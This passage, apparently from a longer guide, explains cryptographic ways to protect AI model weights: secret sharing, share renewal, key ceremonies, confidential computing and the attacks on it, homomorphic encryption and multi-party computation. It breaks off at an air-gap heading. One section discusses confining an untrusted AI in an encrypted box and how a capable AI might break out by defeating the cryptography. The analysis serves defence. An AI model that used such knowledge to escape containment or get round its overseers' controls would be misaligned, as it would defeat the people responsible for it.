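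In 1990, Ueli Maurer proposed another way to get long pads. It assumes a limit on how much data the attacker can store, but no limit on the attacker's computing power. For example, a satellite broadcasts a stream of random bits too long for anyone to store in full. The two sides use a short shared key to select which parts of the stream to record, and they XOR those parts together to make a pad. An attacker who doesn't know which parts they selected has to guess what to store, and will almost certainly miss some of the bits that went into the pad.

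*Optimal Randomizer Efficiency in the Bounded-Storage Model* (Dziembowski and Maurer, 2004) proved that this works even if the attacker may process the stream in any way before storing the result. In the paper's example, the attacker can store 10^15 bits (125 terabytes). The two sides share a 6,000-bit key and listen to a source that emits 100 billion bits a second for about a day and a half. Each records a ten-thousandth of the stream, and they end up with a 1.25-gigabyte pad. A terabyte pad would take 800 such sessions, or just over three years.

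The pad remains secret even if, after the broadcast, the attacker learns the short key or buys more storage. Harnik and Naor, in *On Everlasting Security in the Hybrid Bounded Storage Model*, call this everlasting security. But an attacker who steals the short key before the broadcast can record the same parts of it as the two sides and make the same pad.

A quantum version of the model limits the attacker's quantum memory instead. Researchers have used it mainly for tasks between parties who don't trust each other. *Keyless secrecy against bounded adversaries* (2026) points out that the assumed limit may stop holding as quantum memory improves.

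Ordinary storage already exceeds what early papers assumed an adversary could have. In *Information Theoretically Secure Communication in the Limited Storage Space Model*, Aumann and Rabin gave "terabytes" as an example of how large the limit could be. A single pocket-sized drive now holds that much, and the 125 terabytes in Dziembowski and Maurer's example would fit on 32 four-terabyte drives. Against a state that could store an exabyte, or a million terabytes, a broadcast at the same speed as in their example would have to last about 32 years to keep the same proportions.

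## Can weights or keys be split so that no single place holds them?

Yes. A company that keeps an encrypted backup of its weights in one city and the one-time pad in another has split the weights in two, but a fire at either site destroys the backup. Secret sharing can tolerate such losses. For example, a company can divide a file into five shares so that any three restore it and any two reveal nothing, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

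Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) uses a puzzle to introduce the idea of splitting a secret. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, each group of five needs its own lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each scientist a single number instead.

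### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line. To share a secret among three people so that any two can restore it, the dealer (whoever splits it) picks a line whose height at x = 0 is the secret and whose slope is random. Each person gets the line's height at a different nonzero x.

Suppose the secret is 7, the random slope is 3, and numbers wrap round at 11. The line is

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

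| Holder | Height of the line | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

Holders 1 and 2 have the values 10 and 2, which are one step apart on the line. The change is −8, which wraps round to 3, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from 10 means subtracting 3, which gives the secret, 7. Holders 1 and 3 have values two steps apart, with a change of −5, which wraps round to 6. The slope is again 3, so they get the same secret.

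Holder 1 knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret is 0, the slope must be 10. If the secret is 1, the slope must be 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the share leaves every secret as likely as it was before.

To require three holders instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to fix. A threshold of k holders needs a curve of the form

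f(x) = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₍ₖ₋₁₎xᵏ⁻¹,

with random coefficients. The numbers must wrap round at a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders. The dealer cuts a long file into blocks and shares each block separately, with fresh coefficients.

Shamir suggested having 2k − 1 holders for a threshold of k, such as five holders for a threshold of three. Even if two shares are destroyed and a thief copies two of the other three, the company can still restore the secret and the thief learns nothing about it.

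A one-time pad is enough to split a secret between two holders when both must take part in recovering it. One share is the key and the other is the ciphertext.

### What the shares cost

Each share must be at least as large as the secret, a bound that *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) credits to Karnin and colleagues. In 3-of-5 sharing, someone with two shares must be unable to rule out any possible file. A third share then determines the file, so it must have at least as many possible values as the file has. Sharing a one-terabyte file this way therefore takes five terabytes of storage and two terabytes of random numbers.

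Ramp schemes make the shares smaller by letting an incomplete set of shares reveal some information about the file. In one 3-of-5 version, each share is half the size of the file. One share reveals nothing, but two reveal half of the file's information. Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993), objected that such leaks are easy to measure in bits but their consequences are hard to judge. Half of the information in a weights file might be useless to a thief, or it might save much of the cost of training a similar model.

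Krawczyk proposed shares that are even shorter but only computationally secure. The dealer encrypts the file with a random key and encodes the ciphertext as five fragments, each a third of the file's size, so that any three restore it. The dealer then splits the key with Shamir's scheme and gives each holder one fragment and one share of the key. For a one-terabyte file and a 256-bit key, each holder stores about 333 gigabytes plus 32 bytes. Two dishonest holders have much of the ciphertext but know nothing about the key, so they would have to break the cipher to read the file.

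The table compares these methods with sharing only the key and storing the encrypted file once.

| 3-of-5 method for a one-terabyte file | Total storage | What two dishonest holders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir's scheme on the weights | 5 TB | Nothing |
| Ramp scheme with half-size shares | 2.5 TB | Half of the information in the file |
| Krawczyk's short shares | 1.67 TB | Nothing, unless the cipher fails |
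| Shamir's scheme on the key only | 1 TB plus 160 bytes | Nothing, unless the cipher fails and they get the encrypted file |

### Sharing the weights or only their key

Splitting only the key into shares is common and takes little computation or storage. It also solves the problem of having to trust somebody with the whole key, which encryption alone doesn't. Encrypting the key under another key doesn't help much, since somebody then has to keep the second key.

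But a thief who copies the encrypted file can ignore the key holders and wait for an attack on its cipher, AES. If the company has instead split the weights themselves into shares, the thief has to steal three shares, and no advance in mathematics will reduce that number.

In *Long-Term Secure Archival Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores*, Smith (2024) argues that data that must stay secret for a human lifetime should itself be secret-shared. Several research systems do this, including POTSHARDS. Cleversafe, a commercial storage system that IBM later acquired, uses a computationally secure method that needs less storage. Smith concedes that secret sharing uses a lot of storage and suggests that a secret-shared archive could hold only the keys to a much larger encrypted one.

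For most copies of a model's weights, it is probably enough to encrypt the weights with AES and split only the key. Weights lose much of their value within a few years, and AES has held up better than any public-key method. Splitting the weights themselves is more secure, but it requires separately guarded places and people who will not collude. Finding five of each is harder than paying for storage, since five one-terabyte drives cost almost nothing compared with training a frontier model.

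The shares also have to reach those places. Krawczyk pointed out that most supposedly perfect schemes are only computationally secure in practice because people encrypt the shares for delivery. A spy who recorded three deliveries could restore the file if that encryption failed. LINCOS, another research archive, avoided this with one-time pads made by quantum key distribution, but its link produced only 40 kilobytes of key a second. At that rate, delivering a one-terabyte share would take about 290 days.

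### Renewing the shares

A patient intruder might break into one site this year and another the next. To stop the intruder from combining shares stolen at different times, the holders can replace every share without changing the secret by adding a share of zero to each one. In the earlier example, they could add points on the line 5x, which has height 0 at x = 0.

| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
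|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Any two new shares still give 7. An intruder who stole holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would get 8 and could not tell that it was wrong.

The holders can choose the amounts themselves, without a single dealer. In a 1995 method that Smith describes, every holder draws a random line through zero and sends each of the others a point on it. Each holder adds the points it receives to its old share, then erases the old share. Nobody learns the total change, and the secret is never in one place. An intruder now has to collect the threshold number of shares between one renewal and the next.

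With five holders, each renewal takes 20 messages, each as large as a share. The messages total 640 bytes for a 256-bit key and 20 terabytes for a one-terabyte weights file. They need strong protection too, because a thief who could read them could update a stolen share. Smith knew of no secure archive that had implemented automatic renewal. LINCOS users have to restore the secret and share it again themselves.

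A related method moves a secret to new holders. Each old holder splits their share among the new ones, who combine the pieces into new shares of the same secret. A company could use this to remove a data centre it no longer trusted. The company would still depend on the old holders to erase their shares, because enough of those shares together could restore the secret.

### Holders who submit false shares

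A dishonest holder can make the group recover the wrong secret without learning the real one. If holder 2 submits 3 instead of 2, combining it with holder 1's share gives a secret of 6, and nothing in the calculation looks wrong. With a third share, the points no longer lie on one line, so the holders know that somebody has lied or made a mistake. With four shares and one liar, the three correct points still lie on one line, so the holders can identify the false share.

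McEliece and Sarwate used error-correcting codes to extend this idea to larger groups. Their method recovers the secret even if up to about a third of the holders cheat, however much computing power they have, but each share must be as large as the secret. Krawczyk also designed a version with short shares that tolerates cheating. Bellare and Rogaway (2006) showed in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals* that this version may be insecure if the cipher meets only the weak definition Krawczyk used.

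Dealers can cheat too, by handing out points that don't lie on the same curve. This matters during renewal, when every holder acts as a dealer and any of them could ruin the secret by sending invalid points. In Pedersen's check, the dealer publishes a commitment to the curve, a kind of sealed record that each holder can use to test their own point.

The commitment reveals nothing about the secret, even to someone with unlimited computing power. But a dealer who could calculate discrete logarithms, the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on being hard, could make bad shares pass the test. Smith considers this acceptable because the dealer would need that ability while dealing the shares. A later breakthrough would not expose the secret or damage shares that had already passed. Given the private findings of 2026, avoiding 256-bit curves for these checks would still be sensible.

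### The key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and a chain of signatures lets a computer check that the answers are genuine. The root key is at the top of this chain. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, explains in *Inside the Room* that officials and independent experts usually meet four times a year to use the key.

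IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for protecting the DNS root key. IANA keeps the key in hardware security modules, and three of seven outside officers must insert cards before a module will use it. IANA encrypts backups under a second key, which it splits among seven outside holders so that any five can restore it. No person or organisation may ever hold the whole second key, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

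The backup rule uses secret sharing, so four dishonest holders together would learn nothing about the second key. The rule for using the root key depends on the hardware to enforce it and on people guarding the cards. The published policy gives the same PIN, 11223344, for every card.

Much of the remaining protection comes from doing everything in front of witnesses. At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held in California on 12 August, participants signed the next quarter's keys and destroyed two old modules. IANA published the script, the logs and the footage from three cameras.

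If officers are absent and a signature is about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the officers' safe deposit boxes on camera. If every module fails and the share holders are unavailable, IANA can create a new root key. An AI company that loses the key to its only copy of a model can't recover the model by creating a new key.

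The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an election in November 2025 because one part of a split key was lost, Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports. Three trustees each held a part of the key, and all three parts were needed to count the votes. Moti Yung, a trustee who had helped invent share renewal, lost his. For the rerun, the association chose a rule that required only two of the three parts.

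Secret sharing can't protect the root key, which is a 2048-bit RSA key, from someone who could factor its public half.

### Proposals for model weights

Proposals to split model weights are less developed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes several democracies jointly building an AI that could do almost all economically useful work. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute the parts among its founding members, "if technically feasible". Two-thirds of the members, or six of the nine countries the paper suggests, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. The aim is to stop the United States, which would host half the data centres, from taking the model for itself.

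The splitting is feasible with Shamir's scheme, and if the countries shared only a key, the shares would take up 288 bytes. But once six countries agree to run the model, the weights have to be usable in the data centres, and a host government that seized a data centre might no longer need the other countries' shares. Forethought also proposes kill switches for the data centres, which the leaders of every founding member could use.

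*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to protect models that many strangers train and run together. Each participant holds only some of the layers. An attacker might leave and rejoin until they had collected every layer, so neighbouring participants keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, if one layer multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, the pair could switch to 12 and 2.5, which still gives 30. An attacker who combined the old 6 with the new 2.5 would get 15.

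Changing the weights every 30 seconds added 3% to the response time. Two small models, with about half a billion and one billion weights, worked as well after 10,000 changes as before. To make mismatched pieces work together again, an attacker needed at least 60% of the data required to train the model from scratch.

The method resembles share renewal, but its guarantee is much weaker. Each participant can read real layers, and anyone who controlled one machine at every stage at once could copy the whole model. Long and colleagues accept this because they assume an attacker controls only a small part of the network. They considered Shamir's scheme and similar cryptographic methods too resource-intensive at this scale.

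### Colluding holders and reassembly

A three-of-five threshold protects against two colluding holders only if the five holders are independent. If one administrator manages all five sites, or all five run the same flawed software, a single bribe or intrusion could expose every share.

Splitting a secret can also fail if every share leaks a little. Shamir's proof covers thieves who take whole shares from some holders and nothing from the rest. Smith cites later work on a version of the scheme that uses binary arithmetic, in which an attacker who learns one bit of every share can, in the worst case, reconstruct the entire secret. The attacker could perhaps learn those bits from a chip's power use. Researchers have designed versions that resist such leaks, but these tend to need larger shares or tighter limits on the scheme's settings.

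The whole secret also exists in one place when the dealer splits it and when the holders restore it. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine builds a temporary signing key from three executives' cards and then destroys the key. He argued that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it stores no secrets. That is true between signatures, but someone who had tampered with the machine could keep the next key it assembled.

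A model that serves customers stays assembled in memory all day, so its weights are exposed for much longer than a signing key. To avoid reassembling the weights, the holders would have to compute directly on their shares, as *NOMAI* (2026) proposes for models that several parties train together.

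## Can weights stay protected while the model is running?

A chip normally needs readable weights, so a company that has encrypted or split its weights has to restore them before the model can answer a question. Confidential computing still restores the weights but keeps the readable copy inside a sealed-off part of a chip. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation avoid restoring them by calculating directly on encrypted numbers or on the split shares, which takes far longer.

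| | Confidential computing | Homomorphic encryption | Multi-party computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | The protected part of the chip | Only the holder of the decryption key | Nobody, unless enough parties collude |
| What it assumes | Sound hardware that nobody has tampered with, and signatures nobody can forge | Lattice problems are hard | Enough parties are honest; fast systems usually need a hardness assumption too |
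| Cost | Usually a few per cent of speed | Minutes for one short text, even with a small model | Seconds to minutes per token, and up to gigabytes of traffic |
| What has gone wrong | Repeated attacks through hardware and software | New algorithms for some lattice problems, none practical so far | No flaw in the theory, but too slow for large models |

### How a protected chip gets the key

Intel's main version of confidential computing for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel's older version, SGX, protects a single program. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel announced in October 2026 that its upcoming Diamond Rapids server chips will be the last to include SGX.

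The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, so someone who pulls out a module or controls the server's operating system should get only ciphertext. But according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the processor can confirm that the memory is encrypted but not that it holds the latest value written there. These designs leave out that second guarantee so that they can cover a large memory.

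Attestation, unlike encrypted memory, shows the owner of the weights which program is running in the protected area, so the owner can withhold the decryption key until the right program is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out the procedure.

1. The company encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service keeps the key.
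2. The server starts a loader program inside the protected area, and the hardware records hashes of that program and of the software that started it.
3. The loader makes a fresh pair of public and private keys. The hardware signs a document containing the hashes and the fresh public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved loader. If they match, it encrypts the weights key with the fresh public key and sends it back.
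5. The loader recovers the weights key, decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes much the same arrangement for customers who run someone else's model on their own servers.

The loader contains no secrets, so the company can let everyone inspect its code. An inspector also needs to know that the running program came from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that always produces the same file from the same code, so that each party can build the loader and compare the results.

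Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 can receive the weights encrypted and decrypt them only in its own memory. If an accelerator lacks this feature, the server can still reserve it for the protected virtual machine, but the weights then travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave out connections between accelerators. This is a large omission because frontier models are too big for one GPU and constantly send intermediate results over those connections.

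### Who controls the key service

An intruder who controls the key service can get the weights without attacking the chip. If the service is part of the same cloud that hosts the model, someone who takes over the company's administrator account can edit one rule and have the service decrypt the weights for them. The company can run the service on its own machine instead, but then it has to do the difficult work of building the service securely and checking attestations correctly.

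The safest place for the key is inside the protected area, where the chip generates it and never releases it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's advice for security levels 4 and 5 effectively requires this. RAND also asks for protection against physical attacks and for audited, signed code. Some protected areas have no permanent storage, so the company would have to keep them running to avoid losing the key.

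The company also has to withdraw approval from old loaders. If the key service still accepts the hash of a version retired for a security flaw, an attacker can run that version and get the weights key with a genuine attestation. Secure Boot had the same problem with old start-up programs whose signatures were still valid.

For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights. They also raise the possibility of training the model inside a protected area, so that even its developer never has a readable copy.

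### The signatures behind attestation

Intel calls its attestation document a quote. In TDX, a quote contains a hash of the firmware that manages the protected virtual machine, a hash of the machine's initial contents, and records of software loaded later. It also has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with data of its choice, such as a hash of its newly generated public key. The hashes use SHA-384, which no published attack weakens.

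The signature is a bigger concern. Documentation for Intel's attestation library lists ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature method, on the curve P-256, and marks the P-384 option "currently not supported". A second P-256 key certifies the key that signs the quotes. AMD uses P-384 with SHA-384, according to pkg.go.dev's *abi* (2024), which documents a software library for reading AMD's reports. NVIDIA's published verifier for the H100 also checks ECDSA signatures on P-384.

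| Chip maker | Attestation signature | Usual security level |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (TDX and SGX) | ECDSA on P-256 | 128 bits, probably less since the private findings of 2026 |
| AMD (SEV-SNP) | ECDSA on P-384 | 192 bits |
| NVIDIA (H100) | ECDSA on P-384 | 192 bits |

Intel's choice matters because most of the evidence about those findings points to P-256. Each quote includes the public key that verifies it. Someone who could calculate the matching private key could forge a quote on any computer, without access to an Intel chip, and ask the key service for the key to a frontier model's full weights. In a server that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs, the stronger NVIDIA signature may not help, because the key service releases the key to the virtual machine on the Intel side.

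A company can reduce the danger without waiting for new chips by configuring its key service to accept requests only over an internal network and only from servers the company installed itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel also plans to add post-quantum cryptography to TDX.

The key service's reply needs protection for longer than the signature does. If the loader's fresh public key is an RSA or elliptic-curve key, a spy could copy the reply and the encrypted weights now and decrypt both later with a quantum computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list this risk. Using ML-KEM as well for this one short message would add almost no overhead.

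### Attacks with cheap hardware

In autumn 2025, university researchers disclosed three physical attacks on confidential computing, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026. All four use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Reply from the chip makers |
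|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Intel: out of scope |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | Intel: out of scope; keep servers in secure premises |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Neither company plans a fix |
| DDRop | Intel TDX, newer versions of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | Both had advance notice |

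Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, extracted sensitive information from protected servers. TEE.fail did more damage to attestation because it extracted signing keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. With those keys, an attacker could also pass NVIDIA's checks while running an AI workload without protection. A key service would then send the key to the weights to a machine whose owner could read everything.

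To use DDRop, an attacker needs control of the server's software and brief, one-time physical access to install the board. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that on Intel TDX the attacker can forge the evidence that a virtual machine is trustworthy. They suggest an attacker might get physical access through a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery, or a government that compels the data centre to cooperate.

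Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that its memory encryption is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise states that its arrangement does not protect against physical attacks.

Chip makers are entitled to exclude physical attacks from what their processors protect against, but doing so conflicts with how confidential computing is sold. It is sold mainly as a way to protect data from the company that operates the server, which has physical access to the machine every day. The exclusion also leaves a gap in RAND's plan, which calls for protected areas to resist physical attacks at levels 4 and 5. A processor whose maker excludes those attacks can't meet that condition by itself.

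An AI company that owns its data centres can fill much of the gap with guards, cameras, inspections of new equipment and a rule that nobody works on a server alone. A company that sends its weights to a customer's premises or a foreign cloud can't rely on these measures. Confidential computing still makes theft harder there, because a thief has to open a server and attach a device instead of just copying a file. That deters a curious administrator but is unlikely to deter an intelligence service that can compel whoever runs the site to cooperate.

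### Attacks through software

Several attacks from 2026 needed no physical access to the hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP. It lets whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, read and change a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data from inside AMD processors, including the contents of protected virtual machines. AMD assigned that flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671.

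*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only way to extract the seed of the attestation keys from AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. An owner who relies on attestation to show that a chip has the latest security fixes could then accept a chip that lacks them. AMD's stronger curve doesn't help if an attacker can copy the private key out of the chip.

The message exchange around attestation can also fail when every chip works as intended. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections, and found that a user could check a genuine server but still send encrypted data to a malicious one. None of the seven methods the researchers tried for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental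 flaw* (2026). Affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The protocol checks which software a machine is running but not where the machine is, so a key service has another reason to keep its own list of approved servers.

These attacks all exploited the hardware and software around the cryptography. None broke AES or calculated a private key from a public one, so stronger algorithms would not have stopped them. For now, they are a more immediate danger to the weights of a running model than any advance against P-256.

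### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip with readable data. The chip receives ciphertexts, does arithmetic on them and returns another ciphertext, which only the key holder can decrypt.

A small example shows how. Suppose numbers wrap round at 1,000 and the secret key is 37. To encrypt a digit m, the key holder picks a random number a and a small error e, and publishes a together with

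b = 37a + 100m + e (mod 1000).

To decrypt, the key holder subtracts 37a from b and rounds to the nearest hundred. The table shows 2 encrypted with a = 15 and an error of 3, and 4 encrypted with a = 22 and an error of −2.

| Ciphertext | a | b | b − 37a | Decrypted digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of 2 | 15 | 758 | 203 | 2 |
| Encryption of 4 | 22 | 212 | 398 | 4 |
| The two added together | 37 | 970 | 601 | 6 |
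| Encryption of 2, multiplied by 3 | 45 | 274 | 609 | 6 |

A computer can produce the last two rows from the first two without knowing the key. Anyone could find a key this small by trying every number below 1,000. Real schemes hide the key in equations with thousands of unknowns, so their security depends on the same family of lattice problems as ML-KEM.

Multiplying by 3 also tripled the error, from 3 to 9. If the error reached 50, the digit would round to the wrong value. Multiplying two encrypted numbers increases the error much faster. Craig Gentry found a way round this in 2009. The computer runs the decryption procedure in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and produces a new ciphertext of the same number with a smaller error. Repeating this step lets the calculation continue for as long as necessary, but it takes up much of the running time.

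Language models also use operations other than addition and multiplication, and many schemes approximate those with long sums of products. THOR, a system by Jungho Moon and colleagues (2024), took about ten minutes on one GPU to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights. The same GPU would take milliseconds without encryption. Frontier models have thousands of times as many weights.

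Even that figure makes the technique look more practical for guarding weights than it is. Systems like THOR are designed to protect the user, so they encrypt the user's text and leave the weights readable to the server. Hiding the weights too would require multiplying encrypted numbers by each other, which takes longer, and storing a far larger file. In one common configuration, a ciphertext holding 32,768 numbers takes up about 25 megabytes, or about 750 bytes per number. A one-terabyte model with a trillion weights would grow to about 750 terabytes.

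Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI services need. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, was more hopeful, calling such methods computationally demanding but scalable. She gave no figures, and for large models the published running times support Pattern Labs and Anthropic's view. Ganji also warned that someone who measures a chip's physical emissions might extract the weights even while the user's data stays encrypted.

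The lattice results of 2026 matter more for homomorphic encryption than for ML-KEM. Anthropic's quantum algorithm works best against large blocks, and homomorphic schemes for language models often use a single block of width 32,768 or 65,536, compared with 256 in ML-KEM. The published estimates of the resources the attack needs cover only ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the security margin for homomorphic encryption is less certain.

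### Christiano's encrypted box

In a December 2010 LessWrong post called *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed confining an untrusted AI by running the whole program under Gentry's homomorphic encryption. The computer would handle only ciphertext, so no one outside could understand the AI's results until the key holder decrypted them. The key holder could stay well away from that computer and decrypt only one narrow answer, preferably one that people could check.

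The encryption Christiano proposed for confining an AI would also protect its weights, because a thief who copied the machine's entire memory couldn't read any of it. However, the encryption would slow the AI down enormously.

The main objection is that an AI dangerous enough to need such a box might be clever enough to break it. The box depends on a hardness assumption, and the failure of human experts to refute that assumption is weak evidence that a much more capable mathematician would also fail. In 2010 the objection was speculative, but AI systems have since found new algorithms for lattice problems of the same general kind.

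Those algorithms don't open the box, since the strongest needs a large quantum computer. But the security argument rests on the limits of the system inside the box, so it is weakest for the most capable systems, which the proposal most needs to contain. Encryption also can't make the decrypted answer safe to act on. Multi-party computation can provide a box that relies on missing information instead of a hard problem, which would at least remove the first difficulty.

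### Calculating on shares

With Shamir's scheme, holders can calculate on a secret without reconstructing it. Suppose three holders have shares of 7 on the line 7 + 3x and shares of 2 on the line 2 + 4x, with numbers that wrap around at 11. Each holder can add their own two shares without sending a message, and the results are shares of 9 because they lie on the line 9 + 7x.

Multiplication is harder. If each holder multiplies their own two shares, the results encode the right product, 14, which wraps round to 3. But multiplying two lines gives a parabola, here 3 + x + x², so restoring the secret takes all three holders instead of two. After another multiplication, three holders would not be enough.

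The holders therefore turn the curve back into a line after each multiplication. Each holder treats their product as a new secret, splits it with a fresh random line, keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. A parabola's height at x = 0 is 3p₁ − 3p₂ + p₃, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. Each of the three holders applies this formula to the three shares they now have. In the table, the holders used the random lines 5 + 2x, 9 + x and 4 + 6x.

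| Holder | Share of 7 | Share of 2 | Added | Multiplied | New share of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The new shares lie on the line 3 + 9x, so any two holders can recover the product, 3, but no single holder learns anything. Addition and multiplication are enough for any calculation a computer can do, including running a language model. One secret can be a weight and the other a number from the user's question.

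### What the 1988 theorems guarantee

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson, and separately David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, proved that a group can carry out any calculation this way with information-theoretic security. The security holds only if the number of members who collude stays below a limit, which depends on whether those members follow the protocol.

If the colluders follow the procedure and only pool what they see, they must make up less than half the group for the secret to stay protected. This limit comes from the multiplication step. To keep a secret from t colluders, the holders need a curve that takes t + 1 points to determine. Multiplying two such curves gives one that takes 2t + 1 points, so the group needs at least 2t + 1 members.

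If the colluders can also send false numbers, they must make up less than a third of the parties. Correcting t false points takes 2t points beyond the t + 1 that determine the curve, or 3t + 1 in total. With ten parties, the guarantee holds when up to four pool their information, but only when up to three actively cheat. The following year, Tal Rabin and Ben-Or showed that security is possible against any number of cheaters below half, if the parties can broadcast messages to the whole group and accept a tiny chance of error.

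The theorems assume that each pair of parties has a private channel. Keeping the full guarantee requires encrypting all the traffic with a one-time pad, as with the delivery of stored shares.

The theorems also don't help with two parties, such as a model's owner and a user who don't trust each other, because they protect against fewer than half of the parties, which here means none. General two-party systems always need a hardness assumption.

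### Time and traffic per token

Sending shares after every multiplication would be impractical for a language model. The seven-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model multiplies by a weight about 6.6 billion times per token. With three parties, each multiplication takes six messages. At eight bytes per message, one token would require more than 300 gigabytes of traffic.

A model mostly adds up long lists of products. The holders can add their local products together before exchanging anything, so they need one exchange for each total instead of one for each product. This Llama model computes about 1.4 million such totals per token, so the traffic falls to around 67 megabytes. The remaining operations, such as comparing numbers or turning scores into probabilities, each take many exchanges and add much more traffic.

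PUMA, a three-party system that Ye Dong and colleagues published in 2023, ran this model on shares. Each token took around five minutes and close to two gigabytes of traffic. The same year, Kanav Gupta and colleagues published SIGMA, a two-party system that uses GPUs and does much of the work in advance. It ran GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, in 7.4 seconds.

SIGMA and PUMA are both only computationally secure. SIGMA has to be, because it has only two parties. PUMA has three and could in principle have avoided a hardness assumption, but its parties expand short shared seeds into the random numbers they need, as in most fast systems. PUMA also assumes that the parties follow the procedure and that no two of them collude.

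A version with truly random numbers and one-time pads is conceivable. A courier can carry 40 terabytes of pad on ten drives. At two gigabytes per token, that would last for 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 words of English. At five minutes per token, the parties would take 69 days to use it up, so the slow computation would limit them far more than the supply of pads.

Distance between the parties adds further delay because many exchanges can't start until the previous one finishes. If generating a token took 1,000 consecutive exchanges between cities 10 milliseconds apart, the messages alone would take ten seconds. Moving the parties into one building would cut the delay, but it would also put all the shares within reach of the same guards and administrators.

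These speeds are too slow for serving a frontier model to the public. They might suit rare, valuable uses, such as running a few queries on a small model whose owners don't trust any single place to hold it. For everyday use, a company still has to decrypt its weights on a chip. It should use confidential computing there, which stops many software intruders with little overhead, but protect the building as if an intruder inside could read the chip's memory.

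### Signing without assembling the key

Calculating on shares is much more practical for keys than for weights, because signing takes far less arithmetic than running a language model. For example, a toy RSA key might have a private exponent of 7 and use arithmetic that wraps round at 33. The owner splits 7 into 2, 4 and 1 and gives one part to each of three holders. To sign the number 2, the holders calculate 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16 and 2¹ = 2. Multiplying these gives 128, which wraps round to 29, the same signature the whole key would produce from 2⁷.

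Each holder sends one number, and nobody ever assembles the private key, whereas Shamir's cheque-signing machine assembles it briefly. Other versions work when some of the holders are absent. Splitting the key doesn't protect it against someone who can factor the public modulus. A company can keep its firmware-signing key permanently split if the holders exchange a few short messages for each signature.

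## Does an air gap give a guarantee that no computation can break?

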